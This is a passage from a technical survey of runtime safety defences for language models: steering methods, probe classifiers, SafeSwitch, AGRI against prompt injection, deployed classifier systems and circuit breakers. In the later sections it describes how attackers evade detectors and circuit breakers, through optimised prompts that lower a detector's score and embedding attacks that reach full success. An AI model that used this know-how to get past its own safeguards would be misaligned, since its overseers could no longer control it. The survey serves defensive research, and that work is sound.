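AdaSteer needs the second coefficient, λ_c, because even harmless requests receive the weak push towards refusal. Zhao and colleagues subtract the average for answered harmful prompts from the average for answered harmless ones, and set λ_c by a request's position along that difference. In Llama, ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, received an average λ_r of 0.09 and an average λ_c of 0.22. Prompts from one automated attack averaged 0.08 for λ_r and 0.01 for λ_c, so λ_r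 alone could not have separated the two groups. Without the compliance term, the share of harmless but alarming prompts that Llama answered fell from 97.8% to 74.4%, while its defence against jailbreaks hardly changed.

The two terms are more closely related than they look. In the published formula, v_c is the refusal vector multiplied by its dot product with the harmlessness difference d:

v_c = v_r(v_r·d)

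At any one layer, the edit can therefore be written as

h' = h + [λ_r + λ_c(v_r·d)]·v_r.

Both terms move the activation along the same line, so the second measurement changes only the net movement along that line. The activation for a harmless request stays close to its original value only if the two terms nearly cancel, which the method does not guarantee.

Measuring harmfulness is also less reliable in some models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, harmless prompts and jailbreaks overlapped in position, and the fitted line for λ_c sloped the opposite way from Llama's. Zhao and colleagues attribute AdaSteer's good results on Qwen to the further tuning on the validation prompts. Those results are therefore weaker evidence for a general law about where harmful prompts lie.

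### How AlphaSteer derives its edit

AlphaSteer replaces the separate measurements with one matrix. For each steered layer, Sheng and colleagues compute a push s directly from the activation:

s = Δh, and h' = h + λs

The matrix Δ should give a push of zero for harmless prompts and the refusal vector r for harmful ones. Write the activations of the harmless training prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b and those of the harmful training prompts as the columns of H_m. Let R be a matrix in which every column is r. The two requirements are then

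ΔH_b = 0 and ΔH_m ≈ R.

The first requirement restricts Δ to directions that the harmless prompts do not use. A vector x is in the null space of H_b if it is perpendicular to every harmless training activation. Checking thousands of activations one by one would be slow, but there is a shortcut:

xᵀ(H_bH_bᵀ)x = |H_bᵀx|²

The right-hand side is zero only when x is perpendicular to every column of H_b. The null space is therefore spanned by the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ with eigenvalue zero. The size of this matrix depends on the number of dimensions, not the number of prompts. If U has those eigenvectors as its columns, P = UUᵀ is a projection that keeps the part of an activation in the null space and removes the rest. Sheng and colleagues set Δ = MP. Since PH_b = 0, ΔH_b = 0 for any M.

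They then choose M by regularised least squares, which minimises

|MPH_m − R|² + β|MP|².

The first term penalises pushes that differ from r. The second penalises large entries in the matrix, to reduce overfitting, and β sets its weight. With X = PH_m, the solution is

M = RXᵀ(XXᵀ + βP)⁺,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also exists for matrices that cannot be inverted.

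A two-dimensional case shows what this does. Suppose all the harmless training activations lie along (1,0), and the one harmful example, (1,2), must receive a push of (0,4). The null space is the line along (0,1), so P erases the first number and keeps the second. The harmful example becomes (0,2). With β = 0, the fit has to turn (0,2) into (0,4), so it doubles the second number:

Δ(x,y) = (0,2y)

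The table uses β = 0. With β = 1, the factor would be 1.6 instead of 2, and the harmful example would receive (0, 3.2).

| Input | Activation | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, along the training direction | (3,0) | (0,0) |
| Harmful training example | (1,2) | (0,4) |
| Unseen harmless request | (4,1) | (0,2) |
| Unseen harmful request | (5,0.2) | (0,0.4) |

### What the null-space guarantee covers

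Δ sends all harmless training activations and any weighted sum of them to zero, so the guarantee also covers new prompts whose activations are such sums. This guarantee is stronger than any a threshold offers because it holds at every dose λ.

The guarantee does not cover all harmless requests. The request at (4,1) uses a direction that was absent from the harmless training data, so it receives half the push meant for a harmful prompt. There is no guarantee for harmful requests. The one at (5,0.2) lies almost entirely in the harmless direction and receives a tenth of the intended push. Raising λ tenfold would give this harmful request the full push of 4, but it would also give the harmless request at (4,1) a push of 20.

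In a real model, the guarantee is approximate even for the training prompts. Sheng and colleagues used more than 14,000 harmless prompts, while Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions. With that many prompts, some activations will usually have at least a small component in any given direction, so there is no exact null space. AlphaSteer therefore treats the smallest eigenvalues as zero. At the usual ratio of 0.6, this covers about 2,458 of Llama's directions. Activations from harmless prompts have only small components in these directions, so steering changes them slightly rather than not at all.

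How well this works on new subjects depends on how much of the activations from prompts on those subjects the harmless data already covers. To test this, Sheng and colleagues removed all the mathematics from the harmless training set. Coverage, roughly the share of a mathematics prompt's squared activation length that lies within the protected directions, fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Llama's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems stayed at 84%, and Qwen's fell from 95% to 91%. This is encouraging because CAST's threshold failed under this kind of shift. Mathematics may be an easy case, though, since its vocabulary has little in common with that of harmful requests. Harmless questions about weapons or drugs are more likely to share directions with the harmful prompts.

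A general knowledge test could miss a rise in unnecessary refusals. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) compared four steering methods, including CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer. They found that MMLU scores can stay nearly unchanged while a model starts refusing harmless prompts that resemble a harmful one.

For the harmful side, the fit used 2,000 prompts, half of them from a large collection of jailbreaks. Sheng and colleagues kept the attacks in their main test out of this set, and AlphaSteer still blocked most of them. But the push can be weak on unfamiliar inputs. Against one further attack, Llama refused none of the prompts at λ = 0.4, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at 0.5. This sensitivity to λ would be expected if the prompts lay mostly in harmless directions, like the request at (5,0.2).

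The linear form seems to matter as well. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the linear fit with a small neural network, defence against attacks improved slightly, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered fell from 91.2% to 63.6%. They suspect overfitting. Multiplying the matrix by an activation takes about 17 million multiplications per token at each steered layer, or roughly 0.2% of the model's computation.

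### Feedback and capping

Control engineers often set a correction from the error that remains, as a thermostat does with temperature. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this idea to the strength of a steering vector. They treat the layers of a model as successive moments in time. The error r(k) is the difference at layer k between the average activation for the desired kind of prompt and the average for the undesired kind. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of this error, which engineers call proportional control and which can leave a persistent error. Nguyen and colleagues add two more terms:

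u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d·[r(k) − r(k−1)]

The middle term accumulates past errors, so it keeps adding to the correction while an error persists. The last term responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces overshoot. Suppose the errors at three successive layers are 4, 2 and 1, and the three constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The correction at the third layer is then 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55, compared with 1 under proportional control alone.

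The developer applies this feedback while computing the vectors, using averages over training prompts, and every request then receives the same vectors. So despite its name, the method is a way to design a better fixed edit. In a test on toxic text, it reduced the toxicity rate of Gemma 2 2B from 4.17% to 0.51%, while a similar method with only the proportional term reduced it to 0.68%. The difference between the two methods is smaller than the reported variation across ten runs.

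One variant that Kwon and colleagues tested uses feedback from the current answer. At each token, it measures how closely the activation aligns with refusal. As the alignment grows, it lowers the refusal dose and raises the alternative dose. This did slightly better than the standard schedule, which depends only on the number of tokens generated and so can shift to the alternative before the model has refused.

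Activation capping, which keeps the component along the assistant direction at or above a minimum τ, also sets the size of its edit from the current activation. The edit equals the shortfall, so it cannot overshoot τ and there is no separate strength to tune. Threshold errors matter less than for a gate. If τ is 0.1 too high, no activation moves by more than an extra 0.1 at that layer, whereas a gate with a misplaced threshold applies the full edit to some requests by mistake. But the assistant direction represents a persona, not harm. If a model answers a harmful request in its usual assistant manner, the component stays above τ and capping does nothing.

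## Classifier-triggered action: edit the model, refuse, or switch to another model

CAST and ALTSTEER determine when to act by comparing an activation with a direction extracted from example prompts. A developer can instead train a classifier on labelled examples and act whenever its score is high enough. The system can then edit the model, return a prepared refusal or pass the request to another model. Editing is the most complex of these, so it is justified only if it does something the other two can't.

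### How a classifier becomes a trigger

A linear probe turns an activation h into a score z, and the score into a probability p:

z = w·h + b

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is near 1 for harmful examples and near 0 for harmless ones. For example, a probe with w = (0,4) and b = −6 gives a probability of 0.12 to the earlier average for harmless prompts, (3,1), and 0.88 to the average for harmful ones, (3,2). Because its weights ignore the first number, it also gives 0.12 to the mathematics prompt at (1,1), which CAST's cosine placed on the harmful side. But if an irrelevant feature accompanies harm in the training data, the probe may rely on that feature too.

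A separate classifier, often a smaller language model, takes the text as input and has to process every token again, whereas a probe reuses activations that the protected model already computes.

Developers also choose when to score. Scoring only the prompt, as CAST does, lets the system act before the answer begins but misses an answer that turns harmful later. Scoring every token of the answer covers that case, but a single odd token can trigger the safeguard. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore averages its scores over a sliding window of tokens during training. Its loss function also gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the label, since a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly.

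A single score for a whole prompt has to combine the scores of its tokens, and a plain average works badly on long texts. If one token scores 6 and three score −2, the average is 0. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, describe a detector that weights each token by its own score:

s = Σ softmax(τs)_t · s_t

With τ = 1, the same four tokens give 5.99. Ten more tokens at −2 would lower this only to 5.97, but would lower the plain average to −1.43.

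Researchers often set the threshold at p = 0.5, which makes sense only if both kinds of error cost the same. Suppose that acting on a harmful request prevents a harm of size H, and acting on a harmless one costs C. Acting is worthwhile if pH exceeds (1 − p)C, which means

p > C/(C + H).

If H is nine times C, the threshold should be 0.1. This calculation needs an accurate p, but a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples will overestimate p in traffic where harm is rare.

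Another approach is to choose what share of harmless prompts the detector may flag and derive the threshold from that. On Falcon-Mamba 7B, one of Bosco and Srinivasan's detectors gave harmful prompts a typical z of about 8 and harmless ones about −24. Allowing 1% false positives lowered the threshold from the usual z = 0 (p = 0.5) to z = −18, so a harmful prompt could score far below 8 and still trigger the gate.

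### SafeSwitch: a probe that turns on a refusal head

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, introduce SafeSwitch, which combines two small neural networks that read activations. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other the probability that the model will comply:

p(unsafe answer) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

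If the first probability is 0.9 and the probability of compliance is 0.3, the product is 0.27, which is below the threshold of 0.5. SafeSwitch then does nothing, because the model will probably refuse unaided. If the probability of compliance is 0.8 instead, the product is 0.72 and SafeSwitch intervenes. ALTSTEER's gate works almost the opposite way, activating when the model already leans towards refusing.

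The compliance probe reads the activations after the model has generated three tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, waiting for these tokens raised the F1 score for predicting unsafe answers from above 85% to above 90%.

When SafeSwitch fires, it changes only the model's last step. A matrix T normally converts the final activation into scores for the next token. SafeSwitch adds a second matrix, the refusal head T_R:

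next-token probabilities = softmax((T + T_R)h)

Han and colleagues trained T_R on refusals that GPT-4 wrote, each with an explanation suited to the request. The table shows results for two of their four models. The harmful requests come from SORRY-Bench. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers on ordinary instructions.

| Model and setting | Harmful requests answered | Alarming but harmless requests answered | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
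|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 58.1% | 73.5% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal head always on | 2.3% | 36.5% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SafeSwitch | 6.6% | 62.5% | 30.6% |
| Ministral 8B, unedited | 80.9% | 79.0% | 37.7% |
| Ministral 8B, refusal head always on | 0.8% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Ministral 8B, SafeSwitch | 7.6% | 55.5% | 32.2% |

As with CAST, the gate recovered most of the lost helpfulness but reduced protection by a few points. It still made both models noticeably more reluctant to answer alarming but harmless requests. The figures for harmful requests are probably optimistic, because Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on instructions from the same two safety benchmarks they used for testing. When they trained it on the other benchmark alone, Llama answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 6.6%.

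### AGRI: a probe that changes an agent's reasoning

An agent that finds an attacker's instruction in an email should ignore the instruction and carry on with the user's task. Refusing to continue would be safe, but it would let anyone who can email the user stop the agent from working.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect when an agent has been exposed to an injected instruction. The probe scores each of the agent's turns just before the model starts to write. The training label is positive if the latest tool result contains an injected instruction, whether or not the agent obeys it. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. On attacks, tasks and system prompts absent from training, the best probes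 for eight open models reached 0.934 to 0.979.

Some of these models still obeyed many injections. Sometimes their written reasoning never mentioned the risk, and sometimes it did but the models did not act on it in the next step. Dong and colleagues' defence, Action-Guiding Reasoning Intervention (AGRI), therefore inserts a short passage against injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probability exceeds 0.5. It stays active for the next three turns. AGRI changes the text the model continues from but does not edit its activations.

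The table compares AGRI with a version that inserts the passage at every turn. Clean tasks contain no attack.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Always on | AGRI | Clean tasks completed: no defence | Always on | AGRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
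| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |

Only a false alarm can trigger AGRI on a clean task, so the drop from 93.8% to 88.2% on Qwen3.5-9B suggests that false alarms reduced performance. The apparent gain on Qwen3-8B is small enough to be due to chance, given 291 clean runs per setting.

The gate's value also depends on the model. On Qwen3.5-27B, a written reminder attached to every tool result did about as well as AGRI without needing a detector. With the reminder, 0.1% of attacks succeeded and the model completed 89.0% of clean tasks. On Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of attacks still succeeded with the reminder.

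A more serious doubt is whether such probes detect the injections themselves. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out that the standard evaluation takes its negative examples from other moments of the same attacked runs. Because injections tend to arrive at particular points in a run, a probe can score well by recognising those points. Simple statistics about the conversation, mostly position, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the injection's meaning. In deployment, a probe that relies on this shortcut would raise false alarms on harmless content that arrives at a similar point.

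Dong and colleagues argue that larger training sets reduce the problem. As they added data, the gap between training and held-out scores narrowed, and a probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks. This shows that the probes transfer, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that all the benchmarks share. The clean-task results are better evidence because they show how much false alarms hurt the user.

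### Does a detector make the edit unnecessary?

If a detector can identify harmful requests, the system could simply return a fixed refusal. Suppose the detector fires on a share d of harmful requests, and the model answers a share a of those it misses. Attack success with a fixed refusal is

(1 − d)a.

If an edited model still answers a share e of the flagged requests, attack success becomes

(1 − d)a + de.

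With d = 0.9, a = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the fixed refusal gives 5% and the edit gives 14%. An edit behind the same detector can at best match the refusal on this measure. The edit also requires choosing a direction and a strength, and checking that the output stays coherent.

Bosco and Srinivasan tested this directly, although they mainly wanted to know whether the refusal direction exists outside transformers. They tested Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which replaces attention with a running summary that each token updates. They also tested RWKV-6, another recurrent design, and Zamba2, which combines state-space and attention designs.

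Their gate scores each prompt once. If the score exceeds 0.5, it adds the refusal direction at several layers throughout the answer. They computed the direction as a difference in means, using each layer's new output before it is added to the residual stream. This choice mattered more than where they added the direction. On Falcon-Mamba, a direction estimated from the layer's new output reduced attack success to 6.0%, whether they added it to that output or to the residual stream. At the same strength, a direction estimated from the residual stream left attack success at 100%, mostly because the judge counted broken, repetitive text as compliance.

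The table gives attack success for one family of known jailbreaks.

| Model | Design | No defence | Gated edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | State-space | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Transformer | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| RWKV-6 7B | Recurrent | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2 7B, edit at attention output | Hybrid | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Zamba2 7B, edit at state-space output | Hybrid | 31.7% | 5.0% |

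On Falcon-Mamba, applying the same edit to every prompt gave the same 5.0%, but the model then refused 86% of harmless prompts that sound alarming. When the detector gated the edit, the model refused 12% of them, the same as with no defence, so the detector confined the refusals caused by the edit mostly to harmful prompts.

Bosco and Srinivasan then kept the same detector but replaced the edit with a fixed refusal. Attack success was zero with either method. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, over-refusal was 47.5% with the fixed refusal and 46.3% with the edit. The unedited model already refused 32.5% of these prompts. The detector wrongly flagged 21% of them, and the edited model refused 94% of those, so the edit reduced over-refusal only slightly compared with the fixed refusal.

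Even this tie held only for the short answers in the main tests, which stopped at 64 tokens. At 256 tokens, attack success on Falcon-Mamba rose to 17.5%, and only 10.5% of the gated answers were coherent. No tested dose both blocked the attack and kept the text readable. On Mistral, the edit raised the success rate of another jailbreak family from 63.5% to 78.0%. The detector had fired on all those prompts, so a fixed refusal would have blocked every one.

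Bosco and Srinivasan accept that the gate "adds no defense strength of its own", but they found that the refusal direction transfers between architectures. They rotated Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba's activation space and removed it there, which raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 10.5% to 44.0%. Compliance was 9.0% when they removed a random direction instead. A company that changes architecture could therefore reuse part of its detector, even if it never edits an activation.

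### Attacks on the gate

In another test, the attacker had the model's weights and ran 500 optimisation steps on each of 100 harmful requests, with the edit active throughout the search. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector fired on all 100 attacked prompts, and the attack success rate was 1.0%, compared with 15.0% without the gate.

The same kind of attack weakened the detector on Mistral. Over three runs, attacks on the gated model succeeded 15.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% when the attacker ignored the gate. With the edit always on, the attack success rate was 2.3%. This supports the argument that a fixed edit has no detector to fool, but the always-on version also refused 69% of harmless prompts. The true attack success rates may be higher, because they were measured with ShieldGemma, a judge that missed some harmful answers when the researchers compared it with human raters on Falcon-Mamba.

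The Falcon-Mamba result is limited because the search tried only to make the edited model comply, not to lower the detector's score. A separate attack used 150 rounds of 64 candidates to lower the score of a detector that averaged over tokens. The detector's firing rate fell from 100% to zero, and attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%. The attacked prompts scored about −7.7, which is below the default threshold of 0 but well above the recalibrated threshold of −18, so the recalibrated detector caught all of them. The weighted score also caught all of them, and a further 200 rounds aimed at that score failed.

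A fixed refusal would inherit any weakness in the detector, so none of these attacks gives a reason to prefer the edit.

### What an edit can do that a fixed refusal can't

Editing the model is sometimes better than refusing, because an edited model can explain the problem, answer the harmless part of a request or continue a task.

There is reasonable evidence that runtime interventions can improve the explanations models give when they refuse. Han and colleagues found that SafeSwitch raised the share of refusals that gave reasons and constructive suggestions from 33.4% to 70.0% for Llama and from 33.1% to 80.0% for Yi 1.5 9B. ALTSTEER also increased safe alternatives on Llama, but more answers leaked harmful information.

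Edits don't always produce these benefits. Kwon and colleagues found that steering methods aimed at safety often gave short stock refusals, much like the canned message they might replace. Even SafeSteer, which aims for safe content instead of refusal, did so in a substantial share of cases. A developer could also instruct an unedited model to write an explanation whenever the detector fires. Han and colleagues compared SafeSwitch with a safety instruction that was always present, but not with one that the same probes switched on, so their results show that an edit can improve refusals but don't establish that an edit is necessary.

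The case for doing something other than refusing is stronger for agents. AGRI blocked most injections while leaving the agent free to continue. But Dong and colleagues report task completion only for runs without an attack, so it is unclear how often an agent finishes the user's task after a real injection. AGRI's success also doesn't show that an activation edit would work as well, because AGRI inserts text. Removing the flagged tool result would be another simple option to test.

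A system can also combine an edit with a refusal. The defence in *ARGUS* (2025), for models that process images as well as text, detects an injection, steers the activations and then checks them with a probe again. If they still indicate that the model is following the injection, the system replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. The model can still complete the task if the edit works, and the refusal limits the damage if it doesn't. The last check can't help with an attack that the probe doesn't recognise.

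### What companies deploy

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, used one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as the model wrote them. The system refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased compute by 23%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the system's successor and the steps that led to it.

The main weakness of the first version was that some answers look harmless without the prompt. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in batches of tokens alongside the conversation so far. Paid red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four in the second test, so these counts alone are weak evidence of improvement. The time taken to find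 attacks that worked on all eight target questions also suggests improvement. Red-teamers found four such attacks on the old system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one on the new system, after 100 hours.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the first version, so Anthropic put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it. The new classifier reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. Its false positives use extra compute but don't lead to a refusal, so Anthropic could set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. Together with newer models and other optimisations, this reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

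The lightweight classifier used most of the remaining compute because it read all the traffic. The final design replaces it with a linear probe and sends what the probe flags to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. This system uses one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. If the first version's 23% overhead is a fair guide, the final system adds roughly 1%.

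In a trial on production traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those flags may have been correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the false-positive rate across all traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no red-teamer found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is strong evidence that the system resists attackers with similar skill and time. Testers with more expertise, using automated tools and substantial effort, found such methods against the earlier two-stage system.

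Google DeepMind also uses probes in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on requests related to cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Existing designs failed when they moved from short texts to long ones. New designs handled long texts, but the probes also needed varied training data to cope with other changes, such as conversations with several turns. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy for little compute. Both companies thus arrived at combining a probe with a classifier that uses more compute.

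### Switching to a weaker model

Since its release in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 has switched to an older model for some flagged requests. When a request is flagged by mistake, switching inconveniences the user much less than a refusal would. It also prevents less harm than refusing, since the older model may give some harmful help.

The threshold formula shows what follows. Suppose a refusal costs a harmless user 1 unit and prevents 9 units of harm, which gives a threshold of 0.1. If a switch costs that user only 0.1 units and prevents 8 units of harm, the threshold falls to

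0.1/(0.1 + 8) ≈ 0.012.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a company might switch models on much weaker suspicion than it would need to refuse. Switching can then catch harmful requests that a detector with a higher threshold would miss.

Switching to an older model also avoids some of the problems of editing the current one. The company has already tested the older model as a complete system, and there is no steering strength to calibrate and no risk that strong steering will garble the text. However, the company has to keep serving the older model.

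The protection from switching to an older model depends on how much less capable that model is at dangerous tasks. Switching works best where only the newer model can provide serious help, as may be true of some cybersecurity tasks. If both models have learned the same dangerous fact, switching prevents little unless the older model refuses to reveal it.

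## Representation rerouting: building the condition into the weights

CAST, SafeSwitch and Anthropic's classifiers all run a detector while the model is in use. Zou and colleagues designed representation rerouting to work without one. The method trains the model once to divert the activations that would produce harmful text. Zou and colleagues call safeguards of this kind circuit breakers, and later papers use that name for the method itself.

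### Why target harmful states

A harmful request can take countless forms, and refusal training or a prompt classifier has to cover all of them. Harmful answers vary much less, since working instructions for a particular weapon have roughly the same content however the attacker asks for them. If similar activations always precede that content, training on the answers should also stop new attacks. An attack also has to keep working throughout the answer, so the defence only needs to disrupt generation once.

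This argument assumes that harmful answers have recognisable activations whatever attack produced them. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found partial support for this in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the signal along a harmfulness direction at the end of the prompt and again over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two of the three jailbreak methods suppressed the signal in the prompt. It returned at full strength in the answer with one of these methods, but only weakly with the other.

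### How the training works

The training uses a harmful set and a retain set. An uncensored language model wrote the requests and answers in the harmful set, and Zou and colleagues removed any that closely resembled HarmBench, their main test. The retain set contains prompts from XSTest, a test of exaggerated refusal, along with ordinary conversations.

Llama 3 8B already refuses many harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues changed its training data in two ways. They added examples of refusals to the retain set to preserve this behaviour. They also added harmful answers without the requests that led to them, so that training would act on harmful content even where no refusal had occurred. The second change lowered average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5%.

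The training leaves the original weights alone and adds low-rank adapters. If W is one of the model's matrices, the adapted model uses

W' = W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. With an inner dimension of 16, for example, B and A together have about 131,000, so there is much less to train. The developer can add BA to W permanently afterwards, and the model then runs at its usual speed.

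Let h be an activation in the original model and h' the activation for the same text in the adapted one. The two losses are

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h')), on the harmful set

retain loss = |h − h'|, on the retain set.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two. At step t of T, the weights are

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) for rerouting, and c_r = α·t/2T for retaining.

Zou and colleagues trained Llama 3 for 150 steps with α set to 10. The two loss weights therefore started at 10 and 0, reached 7.5 and 2.5 halfway, and ended at 5 and 5. The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and training took 20 minutes on one processor.

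### What each loss rewards

The table applies the losses to the harmful average (3,2) and the harmless average (3,1) from the earlier example.

| Text | Activation before | Activation after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3,2) | (3,2), unchanged | 1 |
| Harmful | (3,2) | (6,4), doubled | 1 |
| Harmful | (3,2) | (3,0) | 0.83 |
| Harmful | (3,2) | (−2,3), perpendicular | 0 |
| Harmful | (3,2) | (−3,−2), opposite | 0 |
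| Harmless | (3,1) | (3,1), unchanged | 0 |
| Harmless | (3,1) | (3,1.5) | 0.5 |
| Harmless | (3,1) | (6,2), doubled | 3.16 |

The rerouting loss depends only on the angle between the model's original and rerouted activations, and it is equally low for any angle of 90 degrees or more. It doesn't specify a direction for the rerouted activations, so it doesn't steer the model towards a polite refusal. Under attack, a rerouted model often begins a harmful answer and then produces meaningless text. Zou and colleagues suggest, as future work, mapping harmful activations onto a refusal direction instead.

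The changing loss weights determine how much damage to harmless text the training allows. Suppose that turning (3,2) through 90 degrees also shifts the harmless average by a distance d. The turn removes c_s from the loss and adds c_r·d, so it lowers the total only if d is below c_s/c_r. That limit falls from 3 halfway through training to 1 at the end. Early steps therefore mainly disrupt harmful activations, and later steps increasingly restore the harmless ones.

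### One set of weights, different effects

A single linear rule can leave the harmless average in place and turn the harmful one through 90 degrees:

(x, y) → (8x/3 − 5y, 2y − x/3)

The fixed weights map (3,1) to itself and (3,2) to (−2,3), so one set of weights can have a conditional effect. AlphaSteer's matrix has a similar effect, but it remains a separate edit with an adjustable strength λ.

The example also shows why no one can read a threshold off the weights. A borderline harmless request at (3,1.5) moves to (0.5,2), halfway between the two outcomes. The rule doesn't compute a score or compare it to a cutoff, so there is no number to change if the model starts disrupting too many harmless requests. A real network is nonlinear and may respond more sharply, but its boundary is still spread across millions of weights, so developers can move it only by changing the data or the loss weights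 and training again. If they keep the adapter separate, they can switch the protection off, but only for all inputs at once.

An operator can still observe the effect of rerouting. Zou and colleagues found that the norm of the activations often grew much larger once the harmful process broke down. They suggest using a probe to detect this, then stopping the answer and telling the user why. That would bring back a detector and a threshold, but the rerouting would still work if the probe missed a case.

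### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench without an attack and with nine attacks absent from training. Some attackers had full access to the weights. The table includes a Mistral model that other researchers had trained against a single attack. MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10, and Open LLM is the average of six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Attack success, average | Attack success, input embeddings | MT-Bench | Open LLM | Harmless requests refused |
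|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 92.1% | 7.60 | 65.4% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B, trained against an attack | 31.7% | 46.3% | 6.00 | 61.2% | 10.6% |
| Mistral 7B, rerouted | 9.8% | 15.7% | 7.53 | 65.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.1% | 80.4% | 8.05 | 68.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, rerouted | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.00 | 68.3% | 6.2% |
| Cygnet | 0.8% | 7.9% | 8.21 | 71.9% | Not reported |

Rerouting cut average attack success by about 90% and barely lowered scores on the capability tests. But Llama's refusal rate on 500 harmless WildChat requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, which the capability tests did not detect. Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B, had the best result in every column reported. It combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations, so its results cannot be attributed to rerouting alone.

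The method also worked for agents. When the attacker could force Llama to begin its answer with a function call, Llama carried out 82% of harmful requests before rerouting and 14% after. Its score on a test of ordinary function calls rose slightly.

Representation rerouting needs training examples of harm but not of attacks, and its protection depended on which kinds of harm the training data included. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm and found that each model resisted requests in its own category well. Protection against other categories depended on how similar they were to the training category, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime generalised less than training on a broad one.

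Zou and colleagues also tested whether changing the model was necessary. They trained probes on the same two sets of text, used them to score every token of the answer, and replaced the answer with a refusal if any token's score exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that harmless requests were refused about as often as with rerouting. Over five settings, average attack success on Llama fell from 32.6% to 6.8% with the better probe and to 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral, it fell from 80.6% to 14.3% with the probe and to 11.2% with rerouting. The probe therefore achieved most of rerouting's benefit while keeping an adjustable threshold. These results may overstate how well the probe works, though, because the attackers did not know about it and did not try to evade it.

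### The re-evaluation

The weakest part of the evidence was the attack on input embeddings. The attacker has the weights and directly optimises the numbers that enter the first layer, which need not correspond to real words. Based on earlier research in other areas, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, expected such an unrestricted attack to succeed every time, so success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% looked suspiciously low.

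They repeated the test on the two rerouted models that Zou and colleagues had released. With a better-configured search, the attack's success rate rose to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama. When they also generated 20 answers per request during the search and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, the rate reached 100% on both models. They did this without tuning the attack's settings, and they manually checked the judge's decisions and found no sign that it had overstated the rate.

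The original results reflected the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defence. The rise from about half to 100% is also partly due to a more generous way of counting successful attacks, which is reasonable when an attacker can keep trying.

Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness is not specific to rerouting. Because users of a model behind a text interface cannot set its embeddings, the result is mainly relevant to models with public weights. It doesn't directly contradict the low success rates reported for ordinary text attacks, and it doesn't cover Cygnet.

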